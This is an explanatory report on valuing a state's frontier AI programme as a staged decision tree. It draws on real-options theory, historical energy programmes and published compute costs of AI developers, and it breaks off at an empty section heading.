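# Staged decision-tree models of a national frontier AI programme

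## What a staged model of a national AI programme contains

A staged model of a national AI programme is a decision tree, a diagram that shows a state's choices and the uncertain events between them in the order they occur. The state pays for one step, sees the result, and then chooses whether to pay for the next. Firms value mines and research projects in much the same way.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the standard moves whenever a developer releases a better one. Familiar examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone may download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best proprietary model on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model about six months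 behind.

A national programme is a state-led or state-funded effort to build AI models under domestic control. Governments usually call this "sovereign AI", though they use the term to mean many things. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers any government-backed project with an explicit national purpose and material public money behind domestic computing, models or data. Of its 184 projects, 59 per cent build infrastructure and only 32 per cent develop or adapt models.

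The motives also vary, and include defence, jobs, local languages and fear of dependence. That fear grew sharper in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

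### The four stages

The state pays for talent first. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists data engineers, specialists in large computing systems, people who have trained models before, and testers who try to make a model misbehave. The state also pays for small training exercises, because much of the skill comes only with practice. For the first version of SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, the team trained two small models from scratch, mainly to learn how.

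At the end of the stage, the state has a team, some small models, and perhaps datasets and tests in its own languages. It has also learned whether it can compete with private salaries to hire such people, and whether they stay. Keeping them may be harder than hiring them. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or even years.

In the compute stage, the state spends money on chips, data centres and power. It gains a machine that scientists and ministries can use even if nobody ever trains a large model on it. It also learns whether the chips will arrive and whether the grid can power them, neither of which it fully controls. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, the United States attaches conditions to chip exports, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the lead times for power and cooling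 in years.

**Base model.** In the tree, a base model is a general model that the state's team trains from scratch and that is useful within the country but is not at the frontier. The state pays for gathering and cleaning data, for many experiments, and for the final training run, which produces the released model. Switzerland's Apertus is a good example. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and its team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using 4,096 processors.

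The state now has a model that it can run, alter and inspect without asking a foreign company. It has also learned whether its team can carry a long training run through to a good result, which is far from certain. Lu and colleagues cite Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference.

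The **frontier attempt** is the last and most expensive stage, in which the state tries to match the best models in the world. It pays for a larger team, more compute and a much bigger training run, and must soon pay again if it wants to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best. They argue that keeping pace is harder because the spending compounds each year and the leading laboratories' know-how can't simply be bought. They see no state outside the United States and China as credibly on the way to independent frontier capability.

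If the attempt succeeds, the state has a frontier model for a while. If it fails, the state still has a bigger cluster and a more experienced team, but its model may be no better than one it could have downloaded. Either outcome shows whether the state could match the best models at one date, but is only limited evidence of whether it could do so at the next.

### The shape of the tree

Two kinds of fork make up the tree. At a decision point the state chooses to continue or stop. At a chance point the outcome is uncertain, and the analyst gives each outcome odds. Laid out from the trunk, the tree runs like this:

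1. The state decides whether to start. If it does not, it keeps its money and relies on AI that others have made.
2. If it starts, it pays for talent. Then comes a chance point: a capable team forms and stays, or it does not.
3. The state decides whether to stop with the team it has or pay for compute. Another chance point follows: the chips arrive and run, or they come late, in small numbers, or to a site without enough power.
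4. The state decides whether to stop with a team and a machine or pay for a base model. The team then trains a good one or a poor one.
5. The state decides whether to stop with that model or pay for the frontier attempt. The attempt matches the best models or falls short, and the tree ends.

A bad outcome does not end the programme by itself. A state whose chips arrive late may still choose to train a model, though with worse odds, so a decision point follows every chance point except the last. Later odds depend on earlier outcomes. For example, a team that has trained small models well is more likely to succeed with a large one. Limiting each chance point to two outcomes is a simplification. An analyst can add branches for teams between good and bad, but then has more odds to estimate.

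Each point where the state can end the programme has a stopping value, which is what the state would still have if it stopped there. This value doesn't depend on how much the state has already spent. Suppose a government buys a large cluster and its best engineers then leave. The money spent on the cluster is gone whatever the government does next, so its decision should depend on how it can still use the cluster and what it could gain by hiring again.

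A programme can have a real stopping value even far below the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it produced better translations than Meta's Llama Scout. The example is narrow, but this kind of benefit belongs at the end of a "stop" branch.

These values also change with events outside the programme. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January. A state that finishes a middling base model could therefore have had the same raw ability for free from an open-weight model. Most of the model's value comes from control over it, support for languages that foreign developers neglect, and knowledge of what data went into it. That value falls as chips age and staff leave.

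The model also treats every stage before the last as a compound option. An option is a right to do something at a price, without a duty to do it, and a compound option is one whose use gives the holder a further right. Paying for talent gives the state a team and the chance to use compute well, and paying for compute gives it a machine and the chance to train a base model. A stage that looks like a waste of money on its own may therefore still be worth paying for. To find out, the analyst solves the tree from its last decision to its first, which is called rolling it back.

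*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats an older caution that a series of decisions amounts to an option only if there is a credible right to continue, a limit to the loss, and a real decision to make later. Government programmes may not meet the last condition. If ministers have promised a national champion and a region is counting on the data centre, the government cannot realistically stop, and a tree that includes a "stop" branch will overstate the programme's value.

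### Why the order can change

Talent, compute, base model, frontier attempt is the natural order, but states depart from it, and for decent reasons.

A state can acquire compute before most of the talent. Switzerland decided to train Apertus because it had just launched Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 suitable processors, and wanted to see whether such a machine could handle this kind of work. A state can also rent processors, which lets it test cheaply whether its team can train a base model before it commits to expensive buildings and power lines. But the state has no hardware to keep when the lease ends, so the stopping value is lower, and the provider may be foreign. Abu Dhabi, for instance, uses a cloud service from the American company Oracle that runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in the emirate.

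A state can also adapt an open-weight model by training it further on local text, instead of training one from scratch. Singapore's experience shows how this choice depends on what others release. When the SEA-LION team began, the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use, so the team trained its own. By the second version, frontier models had grown too large for a government team to imitate and models with looser licences were available, so Singapore switched to adapting open models. For the fourth version, it cut the model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region wanted models that were cheaper to run.

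Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. According to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, Singapore used about 76,000 processor-hours to adapt a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million, nearly eighty times as many. Such figures often cover only the final run, so the true ratio could differ a good deal, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

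Adapting an existing model such as Llama teaches a team something about data and testing, but rather little about whether it could train such a model from scratch. In the tree, adaptation is therefore best drawn as a side branch that has decent value if the programme stops there but is poorly connected to the frontier attempt. Adaptation also depends on models that others release. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models, as Washington has restricted American ones. That worry helps explain why the number of national projects training models from scratch more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, when CNAS counted 21, including South Korea's.

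One argument for starting early, whichever route the state takes, is what Lu and colleagues call "capability debt". Skill at building models accumulates through practice and failure, so a state that waits may find catching up harder even as computing gets cheaper. But cheaper computing also means that a state that waits will pay less for the same model. An analyst can include both considerations by adding "wait a year" as a third choice at the decision points, though this quickly multiplies the tree's branches.

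### Three questions for one tree

To decide *whether to start*, the state weighs the cost of the talent stage against everything in the tree that stage might lead to, including the many branches on which the programme stops early. It then compares the result with relying on foreign AI.

The question of *when to stop* comes up again at each decision point, when the state has new information. The state answers it with a rule set in advance, such as to continue to the compute stage only if the team is still in place after two years. A state can be right to start a programme and right to stop it soon afterwards. Critics of programmes that end early often miss this, as do defenders of programmes that should end early.

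A renunciation is a binding promise not to take a given stage, called the cut point, or any stage after it. The analyst values the tree with those branches and then without them, and the difference is the value lost by making the promise.

A state that expects to stop anyway can still give something up by promising to. Suppose a government plans to stop after its base model because the odds of matching the frontier look poor. There may still be a branch on which it would have changed its mind, because the base model came out much better than expected or training suddenly got cheaper. A binding promise closes that branch, which an ordinary decision to stop would leave open. The state gives up nothing only if no such branch exists. The loss also depends on which stage the state renounces. If it renounces the frontier attempt, it keeps the stopping values of its team, machine and base model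 but loses whatever those stages were worth as steps towards the frontier. If it renounces the compute stage, it also loses the base model, unless the terms of the promise allow it to rent compute.

### What others have modelled

Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the open web up to December 2026 found no published decision-tree or real-options valuation of a national AI programme. A real-options valuation puts a price on the freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project. Several kinds of existing work come close.

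Lu and colleagues come closest in spirit to a staged model, though they give no figures. They advise governments to revisit the choice between buying and building, to value small early investments for the options these keep open, and to fix in advance the events that should prompt a review, such as a vendor's price change or a large improvement in open models. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, offers a framework for why and how states pursue partial control of their AI systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led allied project whose plan is effectively a decision tree. The project would begin with a pilot and then take a separate decision on each new cluster and each frontier training run, roughly every one to two years.

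Two other models are more elaborate. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide a fixed budget among data, compute, models and norms, their term for local languages and values. Each extra unit of money adds less than the one before, and spending on data and compute together raises control over models by more than spending on either alone. The best division is the one where the last unit spent yields the same in every category. This helps in deciding proportions, but the planner spends only once, and the model has no probabilities or points at which to stop. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, include time. They map how shortages of skilled workers, chips, electricity and water prompt investment that produces results only after a delay, and how a rival state might interfere. Their map is qualitative so far, but they plan a simulation.

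Valuations of staged choices about AI exist for firms. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) proposes one built around milestones. In Tewari's, a firm can adopt AI fully now, run a pilot, which resembles the talent stage, or wait. At a second date, the firm sees how good AI has become, and if it piloted or waited, it adopts only if doing so is profitable. Its gain is proportional to its own capability multiplied by the level of the frontier. A pilot raises the firm's capability at a modest cost, and it beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds that cost. Greater uncertainty about the frontier never lowers the value of piloting or waiting, and it doesn't change the value of adopting immediately.

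Tewari's model needs more than relabelling to describe a state, because the firm in it uses AI that others build. Each advance at the frontier makes the firm's eventual adoption of AI more valuable, but it raises the standard that a state trying to reach the frontier has to meet.

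## Theory: how a staged investment is valued

An analyst who wants to value a staged programme begins at its end. At the last decision point the state has only to compare what it would keep by stopping with what it could expect by going on. The better of these figures becomes the prize for success in the stage before, and the analyst repeats the comparison back to the first payment. In symbols, the value of standing at the decision on stage k is

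V(k) = max[S(k), −C(k) + p(k)V(k+1) + (1 − p(k))F(k)]

Here S(k) is the stopping value, C(k) is the cost of the stage, p(k) is its probability of success, and V(k+1) is the value of the next decision if the stage succeeds. F(k) is the value left to the state after a failure, which may be the value of a further branch. If the stages take years, the analyst discounts later sums to the present.

Suppose a pilot costs 10 and has a 0.2 chance of success. If it succeeds, the state can invest 100 and get back 250, and if it fails, the state gets nothing. Investing after a successful pilot is worth 250 − 100 = 150, which is better than stopping. The pilot is therefore worth −10 + 0.2 × 150 = 20 at the start, so the state should pay for it.

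If the state instead commits all the money at the start, the same project with the same odds is worth −110 + 0.2 × 250 = −60. Staging adds 80 because the state saves 100 in the four cases out of five where the pilot fails. The staged version breaks even if the chance of success is about 6.7 per cent, while the committed version needs 44 per cent. A binding promise never to make the larger investment would cost the state the staged project's full value of 20, since the pilot has no other use here.

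### Why a losing project can be worth funding

The pilot in this example either works or doesn't, but funders learn the value of many projects more gradually. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when to keep paying for such a project. Their project passes through stages in a fixed order. Each stage costs money that the funder can't recover, and the funder gets the benefit only after completing the last stage. At any moment, the funder's estimate of the final benefit has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far the true benefit may lie from μ. Each completed stage moves μ up or down and reduces σ.

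In general the best stopping rule for such a project is very complicated. Roberts and Weitzman found an explicit one by assuming that the benefit follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), that σ shrinks in proportion to the expected cost still to come, and that the funder reviews the project continuously. The funder should then continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²)

C is the expected cost to completion. Y is a random variable with a mean of zero and the same spread as the benefit, and the right-hand side is the average of Y over draws of at least μ. This average equals σφ(μ/σ) / (1 − Φ(μ/σ)), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. Weitzman and two co-authors later conceded that the formula has no simple explanation.

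Suppose the remaining stages will cost 100. If σ is 50, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is at least about 79. If σ is 100, an expected benefit of 30 is enough. If σ is 200, the cutoff is about −104, so the funder should continue even if completing the project regardless of interim results would cause an expected net harm of up to about 104, before counting running costs. The cutoff falls below zero once σ is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost.

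A wider spread of possible outcomes can raise the value of a staged investment because the funder can stop after any stage. The funder finishes the project if the news is good, and otherwise loses only what the stages so far have cost. The wider spread therefore makes the good outcomes better without making the bad ones worse.

A negative cutoff rises towards zero as the remaining cost shrinks, so a project with a negative expected benefit will eventually fall below it if its prospects stay the same. A funder who started such a project therefore needs good news to continue. Average results are enough only where the uncertainty was small compared with the cost.

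Roberts and Weitzman also considered projects in which uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost. Their example is a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models provide a lot of information for little money. In such projects, the funder should apply a very lenient test for funding the next stage at first, and a stricter one later. If the funder can choose the order of the stages, those that reveal the most per unit of cost should come first. This is probably the best theoretical argument for paying for a team and small training runs before a large cluster, though it depends on small runs being a decent guide to large ones.

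Roberts and Weitzman's rule fits a national AI programme imperfectly. A state that stops keeps its team and its machine, whereas the funder in the model keeps nothing. These stopping values make it safer to start but harder to justify continuing, since the state now has something to lose by spending more. The funder also learns gradually, while a state could lose its supply of chips in a day. Roberts and Weitzman recognised that sudden breakthroughs need different mathematics and left them aside. A decision tree can include both features, so their rule is more useful for its logic than for the exact cutoffs it would give a state.

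### The synthetic fuels study

After the oil embargo of 1973, American officials repeatedly discussed crash programmes to make liquid fuel from coal. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the new rule to that debate, using data from mid-1980. They thought the government should ask whether the fuels looked good enough to justify finding out more, instead of whether to build an industry producing one or two million barrels a day by 1990.

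A government subsidy still needed some defence. Joskow and Pindyck, in *Synthetic Fuels*, asked why private firms were not already preparing to make these fuels if they would soon be profitable. Weitzman and his co-authors answered that a firm which builds the first large plant pays to learn about costs, but its competitors learn from the plant too. The firm captures only a fraction of the profits that this knowledge makes possible, so it may not build even when the country as a whole would gain.

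They put the total subsidy at $10 billion, enough for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. They estimated that this spending would remove $10 of standard deviation from the forecast cost of a barrel. They assumed that, if the plants did well, an industry producing a million barrels a day for 325 days a year would follow after ten years, and they discounted its profits at 5 per cent. These inputs gave a cutoff of $11, meaning that the government should start the programme even if it expected a barrel of coal liquids to cost up to $11 more than a barrel of imported oil.

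The spending decision depended on the gap between the fuel's cost and the price of oil in 1990. Engineering estimates put the cost at $34 a barrel, and allowing $10 for overruns raised it to $44. Oil cost $30, so the gap was $14, which would have justified no government spending if it had lasted until 1990. If only the coal, $12 of the $44, rose in price along with oil, real oil price growth above 1.5 per cent a year would bring the gap below $11 by 1990. If half of the cost rose with oil, growth had to exceed 3.2 per cent a year.

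Weitzman and colleagues concluded that starting the programme was right under a range of plausible conditions, entirely because of the small chance that the fuels would turn out cheap. They also concluded that the government should drop the programme after a disaster, or if expectations failed to improve for some time.

Weitzman and colleagues' cutoff was more sensitive to the amount of uncertainty the programme would remove than to the size of the subsidy. By analogy, misjudging how much uncertainty a stage of an AI programme would remove may matter more than misjudging its cost by the same percentage. The reduction in uncertainty is also harder to estimate. Weitzman and colleagues found no figure for it in the literature and had to infer one from congressional testimony, cost overruns on earlier energy projects and conversations with specialists.

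The study also bears on how many decision points a tree needs. The authors suspected that three or four chances to stop would be almost as good as continuous review. When they allowed only one chance, after all the subsidy had been spent, the cutoff fell by more than half. A tree with four stages should therefore capture most of the value of being able to stop, provided the state really can stop at each stage.

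### What spending reveals and what time reveals

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows that uncertainty encourages investment if only investing can resolve it, and encourages delay if it resolves with time. The synthetic fuels programme faced both kinds. Building the plants would have shown what it cost to make fuel from coal, but the government only had to wait to learn the price of oil in 1990.

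Technical uncertainty is uncertainty about how hard the project is, and the investor can resolve it only by doing the work. In Pindyck's example, the first phase costs 1 and has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise, a second phase costing 4 is needed. The finished project is worth 2.8, less than the expected cost of 3. But the investor can pay for the first phase and give up if it isn't enough, which is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4. The investor would learn nothing by waiting, so should start.

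Input-cost uncertainty comes from prices and regulations that change whether or not anyone invests. Suppose a project worth 3.2 costs 3 today, and next year it will cost either 2 or 4 with equal odds. Investing now yields 0.2. An investor who waits and builds only if the cost falls can expect 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6, ignoring interest. Uncertainty about the finished project's value similarly makes waiting more valuable if that value also changes whether or not anyone invests.

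Pindyck applied the full model to American utilities that had to decide, at the end of 1982, whether to start or continue nuclear plants. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and its expected cost averaged $1,435. With no uncertainty, a utility should have built at any cost up to $1,550, which was below $2,000 because the payoff was years away. Technical uncertainty alone raised this limit to between $1,609 and $1,881. Uncertainty about outside costs came mostly from unpredictable regulation. Adding it lowered the limit to below $1,300 on Pindyck's low estimate of this uncertainty and below $900 on his high one, so the average plant was no longer worth starting. On the high estimate, a utility should have halted even plants that were 40 per cent complete, assuming it could halt them at no cost and resume later.

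In a national AI programme, the team's skill is the main technical uncertainty. Chip prices, export licence terms and the quality of open-weight models will change regardless of what the state does. The talent stage is fairly cheap and mostly resolves technical uncertainty, which suggests starting it early. A large cluster is expensive and exposed to these outside changes, so the state has more to gain by waiting before it buys one.

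However, waiting is valuable only if the opportunity remains. In Pindyck's example the project is worth 3.2 in either year. If a year's delay reduced that to 2.4, because rivals had moved ahead or engineers had left, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (2.4 − 2) = 0.2, no better than investing at once. A longer delay could easily be worse. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for a frontier attempt than for a power station, and how much weaker depends on how fast the frontier moves.

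### Options on options

Financial economists value staged investments by another route. The Black–Scholes formula prices an option on a share. In 1979, Robert Geske extended it to compound options. merton's *Geske compound options*, a page of software documentation, sets out the formula for a firm with two debts to repay. Written for an investment with two stages, it is

Value = A·e^(−q·t₂)·M(a₁, b₁; ρ) − K₂·e^(−r·t₂)·M(a₂, b₂; ρ) − K₁·e^(−r·t₁)·N(a₂)

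A is the present value of the finished asset, q is the rate at which it pays out income, and r is the interest rate. K₁ and K₂ are the payments due at times t₁ and t₂, such as the costs of a cluster and a base model. N(a₂) is the risk-adjusted probability that the first payment will be worth making, and M(a₂, b₂; ρ) is the risk-adjusted probability that both will. The correlation ρ equals √(t₁/t₂). The first term is the value of the asset in the cases where the holder makes both payments, and the other two terms subtract the payments. The limits a and b depend on the asset's volatility, and a also depends on a critical asset value, above which the holder should make the first payment.

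Geske's paper has misprints in its formulas for how the price responds to each input. A later article from Fordham University and the City University of New York, *The valuation of compound options*, corrected them. *The generalized sequential compound options pricing and sensitivity analysis* (Lee, Yeh and Chen, 2008) extended the approach to longer sequences.

Formulas of this type fix the payment dates in advance. *Sequential Investments with Stage Specific Risks and Drifts* (Adkins and Paxson, 2016) points out that they value the project but give no threshold at which to invest, and leave the investor no freedom over timing. The value also depends on the volatility the analyst assumes for each stage. In one case the paper cites, a four-stage mobile payments project was worth €22.10 million if volatility stayed at 54 per cent throughout and €20.14 million if it fell to 35 per cent by the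 end.

Geske's formula also leaves out the possibility that a stage fails. Adkins and Paxson (2013), in *An Analytical Model for Sequential Investment Opportunities*, let the whole project collapse and become worthless at any stage, and derived the project value that justifies each payment. But their solution exists only if the odds of collapse fall from each stage to the next. That pattern is natural for a new medicine but fits a national AI programme poorly, because the programme's last stage may well be the least likely to succeed. Their 2016 model drops this condition but requires other differences between the stages, such as faster growth in the project's value during the final one. An earlier drug-development model by Schwartz and Moon (2000) allows the odds to run in any order, but it must be solved numerically.

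The methods need rather different inputs:

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What remains after stopping or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Cost, odds, stopping value and failure value for each stage; final payoff; discount rate | Whatever the analyst estimates |
| Roberts and Weitzman | Expected remaining cost; mean and spread of the final benefit | Nothing |
| Pindyck | Value of the finished project; expected cost; size of each kind of uncertainty; fastest rate of spending; interest rate; correlation of costs with the stock market | Nothing |
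| Geske | Value, volatility and income of the asset; interest rate; price and date of each payment | Nothing |
| Adkins and Paxson (2013) | Project value and stage costs, with their growth rates, volatilities and correlations; odds of collapse at each stage; interest rate | Nothing |

For a state, the right-hand column is a strong reason to prefer the tree, because stopping values may make up much of a programme's worth. The tree is also the traditional way to value staged projects and the main one that engineering students learn, according to Lewis, Eschenbach and Hartman (2010) in *Funding Decisions for Multi-Stage Projects*. They think the option methods still have unresolved problems. One of these is that no traded asset tracks the value of a national AI programme, so the analyst has to choose a discount rate and defend it.

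### When governments do not stop

All these methods assume that the investor stops when stopping is the better choice. In the two-stage example, the whole advantage of staging comes from not spending 100 after a failed pilot. The main objection to these methods is that governments often spend the money anyway.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, make a version of this objection that also applies to firms and doesn't assume anyone is foolish or corrupt. A financial option expires on a known date at a known price, but researchers keep finding new things to try, so a project rarely reaches a point where it has plainly failed. A team that misses the frontier can propose a model for science or the local language, or another run with better data. The more the choices change along the way, the less structured the decision to abandon becomes, and the weaker the case for calling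 the sequence an option.

Sunk costs add to the difficulty. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation". Suppose that, after the pilot in the example has succeeded, the expected return falls from 250 to 105. That return would not have justified starting the project, but with the pilot already paid for, spending 100 to get 105 is still worthwhile. Continuing can therefore be right even when the project as a whole has disappointed. A minister who should stop can make much the same argument, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two cases apart.

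Politics makes ending a project harder still. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and Banks examined the political forces that act on decisions to continue, redirect or end six American technology programmes, including synthetic fuels and the breeder reactor. Linda Cohen told the Los Angeles Times that cost estimates for the breeder's demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, kept growing, that the government cut back research to pay for it, and that its subcontracts were spread all over the country. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rise and Demise*, enough subsidy can make such projects politically impossible to cancel. South Korea's reluctance to end the first track of its AI programme suggests that the problem persists.

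Yet governments do stop some projects. Copulos (1983) reported that Congress had voted to cancel funding for Clinch River, and listed it among several abandoned energy projects. GAO's *Energy R&D*, a report by the American federal audit office, found that the Department of Energy had generally applied its funding criteria consistently, except to civilian reactors, which the department's support protected from major cuts until the 1984 budget year. Governments may therefore struggle mainly to stop projects with powerful supporters, and a national AI programme is likely to have many.

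One reply from those who favour staged funding is to make someone responsible for stopping projects. The National Academies note that American law gives programme directors at ARPA-E, an energy research agency, the authority and obligation to recommend ending projects that fall short. The directors serve renewable three-year terms. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney found in *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020) that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

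This is encouraging, but ARPA-E runs many projects and can move money from weak ones to better ones. Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, observes that most public funders have little influence on a project after making the grant. He also cites a model in which a funder seeking breakthroughs does best to launch many projects and abandon a large share of them. A state with a single national champion has no other project to move its money to, and ending that project means ending the national effort.

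The state can also make the programme cheaper to stop. According to *Real Options Meet Organizational Theory* (2007), when a project is integrated with its parent organisation from the start, their routines and cultures become entangled, which raises the cost of abandoning the project. By that reasoning, a separate team that rents its computing would be easier to close than a new ministry department with its own data centre, though renting also lowers the stopping value.

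The tree can also include refusal to stop as another chance point. Let h be the probability that the government invests the 100 even after the pilot fails. The programme is then worth 20 − 80h. It is worth 20 if the government always stops after a failed pilot (h = 0) and −60 if it never does (h = 1), the same as if it had committed all the money at the start. The programme breaks even at h = 0.25, so a government that would continue after more than one in four failed pilots should not begin. A rule or contract that reduced h from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the programme's value from −20 to 12, so the government could afford to pay a good deal for it.

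## Spending records: what each stage has cost AI developers

An analyst needs a cost for each stage before rolling back the tree. AI developers publish some figures in technical reports and have to disclose others when they sell shares to the public. Some of the rest come from leaked accounts and outside estimates. Training the base model is the easiest stage to price, because research teams often report how much computing the final training run took.

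### The final training run

Teams measure a training run in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of them. The cost is then a simple product:

Cost of final run = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure Lu and colleagues list in a table compiled from developers' reports. They also list about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, which again works out to $2 an hour. They give no dollar figure for the Swiss model Apertus, but its roughly 6 million GPU-hours would have cost about $12 million at that rate.

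The hourly price is itself uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which gives these costs:

| Model | Parameters | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 1.4 million | $2.1m | $2.8m | $4.1m |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 2.1 million | $3.2m | $4.2m | $6.3m |
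| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 2.8 million | $4.2m | $5.6m | $8.4m |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 6.0 million | $9.0m | $12.0m | $18.0m |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 70 billion | 7.0 million | $10.5m | $14.0m | $21.0m |

DeepSeek's model has nearly ten times as many parameters as Apertus but took fewer than half as many GPU-hours to train. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it with lower-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

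If a developer doesn't publish its GPU-hours, an outsider can estimate them from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the team achieves in practice. Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and 6 million GPU-hours on chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which implies a utilisation of about 32 per cent. At 15 per cent, the low end of Denain and Wu's range for this kind of training, the same model would have needed 12.6 million GPU-hours. Utilisation depends partly on the team's skill, so a state that spends too little on talent may have to spend more on computing in the base model stage.

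Published GPU-hours can understate the compute used even for the final training run. The Swiss report *Apertus* (2025) describes 6 million GPU-hours as an underestimate because the figure leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The team thinks 90 days on 4,096 chips is realistic with overheads. That is about 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $17.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

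The bigger omission is the work outside the main training run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the next version of the model, reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged production runs and an allocation of 9 million for the whole project. The 2 million excludes later training stages, evaluation, small test runs and some unlogged phases. At $2 per GPU-hour, the logged runs would cost $4 million and the full allocation $18 million. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of gathering data.

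### The experiments behind it

Commercial developers also spend far more on computing than their final training runs require. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data, basic research and unreleased models.

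Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, extended this analysis beyond one company in one year when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They took research compute spending from the listing documents and calculated the cost of the final runs with the formula above. They matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model months before its release.

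Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Their share of computation is larger than their share of spending, because experiments usually use chips less efficiently.

Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware the company owns. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for nine months, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for the full year containing those months, so the two must define the spending differently. Still, no plausible correction to these figures would make the final training run the main expense.

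If these shares hold for a state, a final run costing $12 million implies total research compute spending of $53 million to $125 million. The logged runs of the second Apertus project were about 22 per cent of its allocation, close to MiniMax's share. A government that budgets only for the published cost of a model like Apertus could therefore need four to ten times that amount for compute, plus staff pay.

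### What a follower saves

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a developer that already knows can skip much of the expense. A follower that needed no experiments could have repeated OpenAI's 2024 final runs for $500 million instead of $5 billion. More realistically, a follower would still have to experiment. It would spend about $2.2 billion in total if its final runs made up the same share of research compute as MiniMax's, or about $4.1 billion with Z.ai's share. The saving could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

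Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's high share fits the idea that followers experiment less, but it depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent. That figure is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo from the final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. Even so, uncertainty about the cost of one model can easily produce or erase the difference.

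The size of the budgets may be better evidence. MiniMax spent about 1/35 as much on research compute as OpenAI, and Z.ai about 1/23 as much, though both were working behind the frontier.

Followers learn from publications, rumours and the leading models themselves. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. A government may not want to copy a foreign company's product in this way, and the company can try to block the copying.

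The saving from following others also shrinks as a state nears the frontier. A state can train a respectable base model by copying proven methods, but to attempt the frontier it has to work out some that nobody has published. An analyst should therefore apply any follower's discount mainly to the base model stage.

Following the frontier also gets cheaper over time. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computation a dollar of chips buys doubles about every two and a half years. A state that waits a year can expect to pay about a quarter less for the same training, even if nobody's methods improve. Spending at the frontier, however, has been growing much faster than computation per dollar.

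### The frontier's rising cost

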